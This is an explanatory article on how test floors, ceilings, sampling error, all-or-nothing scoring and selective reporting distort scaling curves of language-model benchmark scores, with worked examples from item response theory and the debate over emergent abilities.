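# How score limits and selective reporting distort AI scaling curves

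## What does a plot of benchmark score against model size show?

A scaling curve is a plot or fitted function that relates AI models' performance to their size or to the amount of computation used to train them. Most of the disputed curves concern large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text and then used for answering questions, programming and other tasks. Researchers draw the curve through the results of existing models and extend it to estimate how a larger model will perform before anyone pays to train it. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the curve's shape, which can come partly from the test or from the choice of which models to plot.

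### The vertical axis: accuracy on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school math problems that the model must answer with a number. MMLU contains four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and law. HumanEval contains 164 Python programming problems.

On most benchmarks the evaluator gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Accuracy is the mean of those marks. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over N questions

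accuracy = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

so a model that gets 437 questions right out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 43.7%. The mean gives an easy question the same weight as a hard one. It also discards near misses: on a multiple-choice question, a model that puts a 40% probability on the right option and 60% on a wrong one gets the same zero as a model that puts 1% on the right option. This loss of information matters in the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

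### The horizontal axis: parameters, compute, loss or date

A model's size is literally its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. This number doesn't reflect how much text the model was trained on, so many researchers prefer training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this estimate to public models. For a model with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, it gives about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP.

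Training loss is a third option. It measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Some forecasters therefore predict loss from compute, then benchmark score from loss. The second step is weaker because lower loss does not reliably bring better task performance, as *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a direct fit from compute to accuracy on its own training runs. The errors of the two steps compounded, and the direct fit extrapolated better.

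Release date is the loosest choice. It is always available, whereas the developers of many leading models do not publish how much compute they used. But a date does not describe the model itself, and a trend over time combines the effects of more compute, better data and better training methods.

Parameters and compute nearly always go on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the quantity by the same factor. One reason is that the values span a wide range. The Delphi models, an open series that van Adrichem and colleagues use, run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, a factor of about 33,000. On an ordinary axis, every model up to 10²² FLOP would sit in the leftmost tenth of the plot. The other reason is that loss follows a power law in compute. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the exponent for language models is small, so large multiplications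 of compute reduce loss only modestly. A rising straight line on such a plot therefore shows diminishing returns. If accuracy rises by five points with each tenfold increase in compute, the second five points take ten times as much additional compute as the first.

### Floor, ceiling and sampling error

The floor of a test is the lowest score it can register. With free answers, as on GSM8K, that is zero. With multiple choice it is the chance level, the score that guessing earns, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the MMLU benchmark, reports scores of 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9% for four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from smallest to largest. The first three are within about a point of the 25% that guessing earns, so a reader who saw only those scores would conclude that size makes no difference.

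Chance level is only an approximate floor for scores, because models don't guess at random. A tempting wrong option can pull a weak model's score below chance. Krajewski and colleagues measured the floor rather than assume it equals chance. They trained ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and took their average score on each multiple-choice benchmark.

The ceiling is the highest score a test can register. It would be 100% if every question had exactly one right answer and the answer key always gave it. Keys contain mistakes, though, and a model that answers such a question correctly loses the point. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for questions on which stronger models disagreed with the key *more* often than weaker ones. They flagged 874 of some 19,000 questions, of which 81% turned out to be mislabelled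 or to have no single best answer. (The verdicts came from a panel of language models, not from human experts, so the percentage is approximate.)

Between floor and ceiling there is also noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody has written down. The score of interest is the one the model would get on the whole pool, and the observed accuracy is an estimate of it. For right-or-wrong marking with accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error of the estimate is

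SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With p = 0.5 and 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. With 1,000 questions it is √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.016. Ten times the questions shrink the error by a factor of √10, a little over three.

| Accuracy | 100 questions: standard error (95% interval) | 1,000 questions: standard error (95% interval) |
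|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.3 points (±8.5) | 1.4 points (±2.7) |
| 50% | 5.0 points (±9.8) | 1.6 points (±3.1) |
| 90% | 3.0 points (±5.9) | 0.9 points (±1.9) |

So on a four-option test with 100 questions, a score of 31% is compatible with pure guessing. On 1,000 questions it is not.

The formula fails at the very ends of the scale. A model that gets none of 100 questions right has a calculated standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 3% would get none right about one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but reading-comprehension tests have several questions about the same passage. On one of these tests, DROP, Miller found that the proper standard error was 1.34 points, while the simple formula gave 0.44.

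The models on a curve usually answer the same questions, so a set that happens to be hard lowers all their scores together. Comparing the models question by question is therefore more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Even so, many published differences are too small to mean much. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such tests, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

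### Ability and score

A larger question set removes noise. It does nothing about floors and ceilings, and to reason about those one has to separate the score from whatever the score is supposed to reflect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, puts the point practically: people who want a model to file their taxes care whether it can do mathematics, and its result on any particular mathematics test matters only as evidence of that. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence or personality. Their answer is to posit a latent ability, a quantity that nobody observes directly, and to write down how it produces the score:

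score = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other symbols are:

- θ, the latent ability of the model;
- b, the difficulty of the test, on the same scale as θ;
- a, the steepness, or how sharply the score responds when θ is near b;
- c, the floor;
- d, the ceiling.

For example, a four-option test with some errors in its answer key might have c = 0.25 and d = 0.95. A model whose ability equals the difficulty (θ = b) scores 60%, halfway between floor and ceiling. A model one unit more able scores 76% if a = 1 and 92% if a = 3. Scores stay between 25% and 95% however weak or able the model is.

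This formula comes from item response theory, a branch of test statistics, where it gives the probability of a right answer to a *single* question. Land and Bikel use it that way. Kearns justifies applying a curve of this type to a whole benchmark by assuming that all the questions are equally difficult. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the expected share of right answers equals the probability for one question. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and the average of many S-curves with different midpoints is a flatter S, only roughly logistic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds an index using the same formula with c = 0 and d = 1. In that index, a benchmark's steepness therefore reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty.

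The formula doesn't include compute, but empirically, within one family of models, ability rises by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by ten. Ruan and colleagues derived an ability measure from standard benchmarks and found that it rose almost linearly with log compute within each family that had a consistent training recipe (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, report the same linear relationship for abilities estimated from individual questions. If ability is linear in log compute, a plot of score against log compute must be S-shaped. Krajewski and colleagues saw this in their own runs on two of their benchmarks, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, where accuracy bends upwards at low compute and flattens at high compute.

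θ is not a measured quantity, and it has no natural unit or zero point. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, so each research group fixes the scale by convention. One number also may not be enough to describe a model's ability. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three were needed to reach 97%. Kearns objects that the dominant dimension in such analyses largely reflects model size rather than an identifiable skill. The formula is still useful because it shows how much of a curve's shape c and d can produce on their own.

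### Controlled series and observational collections

The points on a scaling curve come from one of two sources. In a controlled series, one team trains models of several sizes by a single recipe and changes as little else as possible. The models of *Pythia* (2023) share an architecture and read their training data in the same order. The Delphi series has twelve compute budgets, with three training runs from different random starting points at every budget but the largest. Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments. A curve through such a series shows fairly cleanly what its recipe yields with more compute, but it is little guide to any other recipe.

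An observational collection consists of models that various developers have already published. Ruan and colleagues used about 100 of them. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. These collections cost almost nothing to assemble, cover a wider range than any one laboratory's series, and are the only way to include proprietary models at the frontier. However, the models differ in more than size. Developers differ in how much ability they get from a unit of compute, and evaluators differ in how they prompt the models and what tools they allow. Error bars for random error do not account for these differences, or for survivorship bias, which Kearns notes can arise when a company releases only the models that did well in its internal tests.

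### Why a forecaster cares

Score limits and selective reporting distort the curve in three ways. A floor hides progress among weak models, because their scores stay near chance while their ability rises. A ceiling hides progress among strong models, because their scores are already near the maximum. Selective reporting bends or shifts the curve when the plotted models, runs or tasks are not representative of all those that exist.

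Each can mislead people making decisions. Developers use small, cheap runs to choose the data and methods for an expensive one. Safety teams want to know at what scale a dangerous capability will arrive. Regulators also have an interest, because under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, whether a model is classified as a systemic risk depends partly on capabilities assessed through "indicators and benchmarks".

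The Delphi series gives an idea of the size of the error, even with a controlled recipe and no selection of published models. On GSM8K, its models stay at the floor up to about 10²² FLOP, and the 10²³ FLOP model scores 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard scaling law to the models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, which put the largest model's score 13 percentage points too low, at about half the true figure. Extending the fit to models with up to 10²² FLOP, a hundred times more compute, improved the forecast by one point.

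## How do floors and ceilings bend a steady trend?

Ability can grow at a constant rate while a test score barely moves, then climbs quickly, then levels off. A small example shows how. Take a four-option test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, and suppose that all its questions are equally difficult, with b = 0 and a = 1. The formula from item response theory then becomes

score = 0.25 + 0.70 · σ(θ)

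Five models from one family take the test. Each is ten times larger than the last and two units more able.

| Relative size | Ability θ | σ(θ) | Score | Gain on previous model | Standard error of gain, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.018 | 26.3% | | |
| 10 | −2 | 0.119 | 33.3% | 7.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 0 | 0.500 | 60.0% | 26.7 points | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.881 | 86.7% | 26.7 points | 6.0 points |
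| 10,000 | 4 | 0.982 | 93.7% | 7.1 points | 4.2 points |

Equal gains in ability appear as score gains of 7, 27, 27 and 7 points. A forecaster with only the first two models' scores would conclude that a tenfold increase in size adds 7 points. One who drew a straight line through the second and third scores would predict the fourth correctly but would predict 113% for the fifth.

With 100 questions, the first gain might not show. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(4.4² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.4 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −6 to +20 points, and roughly 15% of the time the larger model would score no better than the smaller one. A 7-point gain at this level equals 1.96 standard errors only with about 320 questions. The gains in the middle of the table are about four standard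 errors or more even with 100 questions, although the models improved by exactly the same amount.

### The slope of the curve

The slope says how many points a small gain in ability is worth. To find it, differentiate the logistic function. Since 1 − σ(x) = e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

σ′(x) = e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)² = σ(x) · (1 − σ(x))

and by the chain rule

slope = a(d − c) · σ(1 − σ)

where σ stands for σ(a(θ − b)). The factor a(d − c) is constant. The product σ(1 − σ) peaks at 1/4, when σ is one half. Near the floor σ approaches zero, and near the ceiling 1 − σ does, so the slope vanishes at both ends. In the example, one unit of ability is worth about 17.5 points at θ = 0, 7.4 points at θ = ±2 and 1.2 points at θ = ±4.

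The floor also flattens the whole curve. *The Three-Parameter Model* (de Ayala, 2022), a textbook chapter on tests with guessing, gives the maximum slope as 0.25α(1 − χ), where α is the steepness, χ is the floor and the ceiling is 100%. Raising the floor from zero to 25% shrinks the range of possible scores by a quarter, which reduces the slope by a quarter at every level of ability.

Just above the floor, the curve seems to accelerate. When x is very negative, σ(x) is close to eˣ, so the part of the score above the floor grows almost exponentially. In the table, it rises from 1.3 points to 8.3 and then to 35, while ability rises by two units each time. The curve slows symmetrically as it nears the ceiling. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an online analysis of GPT-3's results at eight model sizes, predicted that benchmark scores would start at random guessing, improve exponentially, and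 then slowly converge on an upper bound.

### Easy and hard questions on the same test

Now suppose that a third of the questions have difficulty −3, a third 0 and a third 3, with everything else unchanged. The same five models score 32, 45, 60, 75 and 88%. The gains are 13, 15, 15 and 13 points, so the plotted scores form an almost straight line.

The slope of the average curve is the average of the individual questions' slopes. At any ability, some questions are near their steepest point, while others are at their floor or ceiling and contribute almost nothing. At θ = 0, the overall slope falls from 17.5 points per unit of ability to 7.9, and the curve needs a wider range of abilities to get from floor to ceiling. Because the limits haven't moved, a forecaster who extended the straight stretch would still overshoot, but at a higher ability.

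So the same growth in ability can look abrupt on a narrow test and gradual on a broad one. The GPT-3 results may include an example. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* rescaled each category of benchmark so that chance was 0 and the maximum was 1. Most categories then rose roughly linearly, while arithmetic and letter-unscrambling stayed flat at first and then rose very fast. The analysis mostly attributes this pattern to the narrowness of the two tasks, since a model that starts to get the trick can apply it to nearly every question. That is an interpretation, because nobody had measured how much the questions varied in difficulty, but the calculation above shows that this pattern doesn't require a jump in ability.

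### Comparing two families of models

Floors and ceilings cause more trouble when someone compares how fast two model families improve. On the earlier test with equally difficult questions, families A and B could both gain two units of ability with each tenfold increase in size, but with B starting higher.

| Relative size | Family A: ability | Family A: score | Family B: ability | Family B: score |
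|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 26.3% | −1 | 43.8% |
| 10 | −2 | 33.3% | 1 | 76.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 60.0% | 3 | 91.7% |

Over the first tenfold increase, A gains 7 points and B gains 32. Over the second, A gains 27 and B gains 16. Neither A's developers nor B's have a recipe that makes much better use of scale, although the first set of gains seems to favor B and the second seems to favor A.

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (size) seems to depend on another (family). Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described the same problem in psychology using an imagined memory experiment. People recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the share of right answers drops further in one condition. Whether forgetting is faster in that condition depends on how the quality of the stored information relates to the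 probability of a right answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship, all of which always rise. With two of them, forgetting is faster in the condition with the larger drop. With the third it is equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth it is *slower* in the condition with the larger drop. We can't tell from the scores alone which curve is right.

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) credit Loftus with an everyday example. On a 100 km drive, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Equal increases in speed save different amounts of time, with no measurement error involved.

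Loftus's rule depends on what a monotone change of scale can do. Such a change preserves order: it can stretch or shrink the gap between two scores, but it cannot make the lower one the higher. An interaction is therefore safe from rescaling if it involves a crossover. Suppose that A scores below B at the small size and above B at the large size. On any scale that preserves order,

θ(A, small) < θ(B, small) and θ(A, large) > θ(B, large)

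and subtracting gives θ(A, large) − θ(A, small) > θ(B, large) − θ(B, small). Family A really did gain more. The conclusion is equally safe if one family improves with size while the other gets worse. In the table neither happens, because both families improve and A stays below B throughout, so some change of scale can remove the interaction. (The change that does it here is the one from score back to ability.) Parallel lines are no safer. Two families whose scores rise by equal amounts may be gaining ability at different rates.

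Knowing that the curve is S-shaped helps only if we also know which part of it the models occupy. Loftus points out that an S bends upward in one part and downward in another, so it can affect an interaction in any way that a general monotone curve can. In the upper half, where the curve flattens, a gap that narrows as scores rise is ambiguous, but a gap that widens means that the gap in ability is widening too. In the lower half, a widening gap is ambiguous, but a narrowing gap means that the gap in ability is narrowing too.

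With three families at three sizes, a check called double cancellation can rule out a common rate of gain even when no lines cross. Suppose that ability is the sum of a part due to the family (P, Q or R) and a part due to the size (s₁, s₂ or s₃). If R at size 2 beats Q at size 3, and Q at size 1 beats P at size 2, then

R + s₂ > Q + s₃ and Q + s₁ > P + s₂

and adding the two gives R + s₁ > P + s₃. So R at size 1 has to beat P at size 3. In one of Loftus's numerical examples, translated into these terms, R scores 50, 70 and 90%, Q scores 45, 50 and 65%, and P scores 10, 35 and 55%. Both conditions hold (70 > 65 and 45 > 35) but R at size 1 has 50% against P's 55%. No monotone rescaling can give these three families equal gains. With real models the verdict would rest on a five-point difference, which takes far more than 100 questions to establish.

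Noise matters most when one family is at the floor. If A truly gains nothing from scale while B improves, no monotone rescaling can remove the difference, since equal scores mean equal ability. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on showing that A's scores are exactly equal. They warn that tests of exact equality have very little statistical power when performance is at chance or at the ceiling. In the example, a model that goes from ability −6 to −4 gains 1.1 points, and detecting that gain would take more than 12,000 questions. Loftus set this problem aside, stating in a note to his paper that his arguments assume no probability of exactly 0 or 1.

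Such mistakes were common in psychology three decades after Loftus's warning. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that only four of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one aging journal's 2008 volume were clearly crossovers. They also stress that floors and ceilings are just the most visible case, since any nonlinear link between score and ability can create or hide an interaction, even in the middle of the scale.

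### Why early points do not fix the rest of the curve

Suppose that a forecaster accepts all this, decides to fit an S-curve instead of a straight line, and has the first three of the five models. Number the models x = 1 to 5. The curve that generated the scores is

X: 0.25 + 0.70 · σ(2(x − 3))

with a ceiling of 95%. Here is another curve, with a ceiling of 70%:

Y: 0.25 + 0.45 · σ(2.6(x − 2.54))

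| Model | Curve X | Curve Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.9% | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 60.0% | 59.6% | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 86.7% | 69.0% | 17.7 points |
| 5 | 93.7% | 69.9% | 23.8 points |

The curves agree to within 0.6 points on the first three models. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these differences are too small to detect. On the fifth model, the curves differ by 24 points. Y also reaches its midpoint earlier, between the second and third models, while X reaches its midpoint at the third.

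Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens in general. The logistic curve that starts from zero solves the equation

y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where k is the growth rate and L is the upper limit. (On a benchmark, y would be the part of the score above the floor.) While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly a pure exponential. Early data therefore reveal k and say almost nothing about L. Nor would perfect data solve the problem, because nothing guarantees that the slowdown follows the logistic formula. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their limit and only then slow down. Below that point, curves with limits of 1, 2 and 5 are identical, and even infinitely many noise-free measurements could not separate them.

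They also ran a simulation in which they drew five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a limit of L = 1, estimated L from the points, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages are weak evidence that the method works, because it assumed at the start that L was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and so would have estimated 1 even without any data. Their simulated epidemic is more informative, because each new fit placed the midpoint close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. A sigmoid fitted to unfinished growth tends to place the start of the slowdown near the present and the limit near twice the current level.

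AI forecasting has a possible recent example of this error. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It found exponential growth, and its own sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to 15 frontier models from the same data and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, about five months before the release of the newest model in the set. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fit to put it there whether or not growth was slowing. Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies one sigmoid for basic capabilities by another for reasoning, and it puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. They concede that the data alone cannot rule out either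 continued exponential growth or a plateau, and present their fits as evidence that the exponential forecast is fragile. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports that narrower point. It reports that four reasonable statistical models fit a later version of the data about equally well and agree about the past, but disagree strongly about the future.

Benchmark forecasters often know roughly where the limits are, which gives them an advantage over people who forecast epidemics or time horizons. If the floor c and the ceiling d are fixed, only the steepness and the midpoint remain to be estimated. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fitted sigmoids that ran from chance to the maximum score, along with straight lines. Its best guess was that the lines would predict scores above 90% too early and that the sigmoids would predict scores that were too low. But evidence for the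 limits has to come from outside the curve, for instance from an audit of the answer key. This applies to the floor as well. de Ayala gives two curves for a single question, one with a floor of 43.5% and one with a floor of zero, that differ by less than two percentage points for everyone with ability between −1 and 3. At an ability of −4, they would predict 46% and 23%. If all the models on a plot are strong, their scores cannot show where the floor is.

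### A check against smooth growth

When a scaling curve seems to stall or leap, the basic check is to ask whether steady growth in ability, passed through the test's limits, would produce a curve like it. This takes a short simulation:

1. Fix the floor and the ceiling from outside evidence.
2. Fit ability as a straight line in log size, choosing the line whose predicted scores come closest to the observed ones.
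3. Treat each predicted score as the probability of a right answer and draw as many answers as the test has questions. Refit the line to these artificial scores and record how badly it fits. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. See how many of the artificial data sets fit as badly as the real one.

Suppose five models score 26, 33, 38, 87 and 94% on the test with limits of 25 and 95%. The scores seem to stall at the third model and then leap 49 points. The best-fitting smooth trend predicts about 25, 26, 41, 87 and 95%. It also has a leap, of 46 points, because ability rises more steeply, by a little over three units per tenfold increase in size. Its worst miss is at the second model, where the prediction is seven points too low, or about 1.7 standard errors on 100 questions. By the usual chi-square approximation to the simulation, more than a third of the artificial data sets would fit the trend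 as badly as these scores or worse, so the scores are no evidence against smooth growth. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the miss would be more than five standard errors, and fewer than one artificial data set in 100,000 would fit as badly.

If the check fails, at least one assumption is wrong, but not necessarily the assumption that ability changes smoothly. The ceiling may be off, the questions may vary in difficulty or share passages, or the scoring may require every part of a long answer to be right. Passing the check on a short test is only weak evidence of smoothness. Models with abilities of −4, −2, −1.5, 2 and 4 would be expected to produce the scores in this example, even though their ability stalls and then leaps, and 100 questions were too few to reveal that pattern.

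## Are sudden jumps in ability real or an effect of the floor?

On some published scaling curves, scores stay near random over a wide range of model sizes, then climb steeply to well above random once the models reach some critical scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

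The scale at which scores left the floor varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Math word problems with written reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
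| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common falsehoods) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context (telling word senses apart) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The Word in Context benchmark shows that a flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing on it, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance with five times as much compute, without the architectural change they had suggested.

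These thresholds depend on the model as much as on the task. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. On 14 of them, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above random, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and architecture as reasons. Training on the test task can also let a smaller model score above random where larger ones do not.

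The weak point of the definition is the word "lack", which in practice means scoring at the floor, where growth in ability barely changes the score.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), blame the jumps mainly on the way researchers score the answers, and secondarily on tests with too few questions. Their argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly. If N is the number of parameters and the average loss per token follows a power law, then

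loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α negative

and the probability of getting one token right is

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Now let an answer consist of L tokens, and give a point only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the score is

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

Here is what that does to an answer of 30 tokens:

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
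|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 4% | 3 |
| 95% | 0.051 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 55% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 74% | 0.3 |

The loss falls by a factor of 2 to 2.5 at each step, so under a power law the five models would be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic size axis. Exact match gains 4 points in the first step and 33 in the third. The last column, L(1 − p), falls at every step. Schaeffer and colleagues measure nearly the same thing with token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

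Tokens aren't really independent, as the paper acknowledges. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than the formula predicts, so the curve rises from the floor earlier but keeps its general shape.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can make steady improvement look like emergence. They found that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even where the scores did not. But they called the scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model picks a single answer and doesn't have to get a long string right.

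Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. This can explain a jump on one question. But the average score on a benchmark rises sharply only if many answers change from wrong to right at about the same model size, and all-or-nothing marking doesn't explain why they would.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

The first test used four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored *the same answers* by token edit distance, and the jump turned into a steady improvement. Since the answers had not changed, the metric must have made the difference. (Four models are few, though, and the largest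 is 26 times the size of the next, so a threshold somewhere in that gap would be hard to see under any metric.)

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. To find candidates for emergence, they used a score that the benchmark's creators had proposed:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step between neighbouring models)

One measure of emergence divides the gap between a model family's highest and lowest scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. The result is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. A family that scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% gets 40/10 = 4, while one that scores 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50% gets 49/1 = 49. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei annotated by hand, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39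 metrics, and over 92% of them came from two, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those two metrics. Both are common ways to mark an answer, and if most tasks used them, they would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues made a more direct check with Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. When they took tasks where LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared error between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

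In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and the rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, and for some cutoffs the count rose sharply. Networks that classify handwritten characters gave the same result when several characters in a row had to be right for one point. So all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump from smooth improvement, but only the first two tests address whether it produced a particular jump in a language model.

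### Success rates too small for the test

A flat line at zero can also come from a test with too few questions. The 80% model in the table above answers about one question in 800 correctly. On 100 questions it has an 88% chance of scoring exactly zero, and it would need about 2,400 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, including the smallest. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

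This is a different point from the choice of metric, because here the metric stays all-or-nothing and the jump softens anyway.

Writing thousands of new questions is expensive, so an evaluator can instead have the model answer each question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count the successes. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.1%. In principle, any rate above zero can be measured this way. PassUntil, a metric from Hu and colleagues (2023), uses repeated sampling to measure performance at much finer resolution. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, summarise its result as gradual improvement with scale.

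Repeated sampling is informative only when the answers are hard to guess. On a four-option question, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on average, so an eventual success isn't evidence of ability. For a four-digit number, the chance is about one in 9,000, so a model that succeeds once in 800 attempts does so about eleven times as often as chance. Repeated sampling also doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, since a thousand attempts at the same 100 questions don't show how the model would do on others.

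### From log-probability to accuracy

If a smooth quantity lies beneath the scores, it should be possible to forecast the smooth quantity and convert it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked at why this has worked badly for multiple-choice tests. They evaluated five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question separately, they calculated how closely a model's result tracked its training compute, and they repeated this at every stage of the calculation that leads to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, it went as follows:

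1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write. For about 90% of the questions, the correlation with compute is above 0.75.
2. Turn the logarithm back into a probability. This preserves the order of the models, so a correlation based on ranks doesn't change.
3. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer, which gives the right answer's share among the choices. Now only 40% of the questions have a correlation above 0.75.
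4. Give one point if the right answer has the largest share and zero otherwise. The correlations drop again.

The damage starts at step 3, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Take one question and three models of increasing size:

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options | Share of right option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1 |
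| Medium | 6% | 9% | 5% | 30% | 0 |
| Large | 30% | 15% | 5% | 60% | 1 |

The probability of the right option rises throughout, but the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Larger models tend to put more probability on both the right and wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability on wrong options could vary by orders of magnitude between cases with the same probability on the right one. These differences don't cancel out over a benchmark, because whether a shift between two wrong options matters depends on how close each is in probability to the right one. Predicting accuracy would therefore require predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and it's unclear whether anyone can do that.

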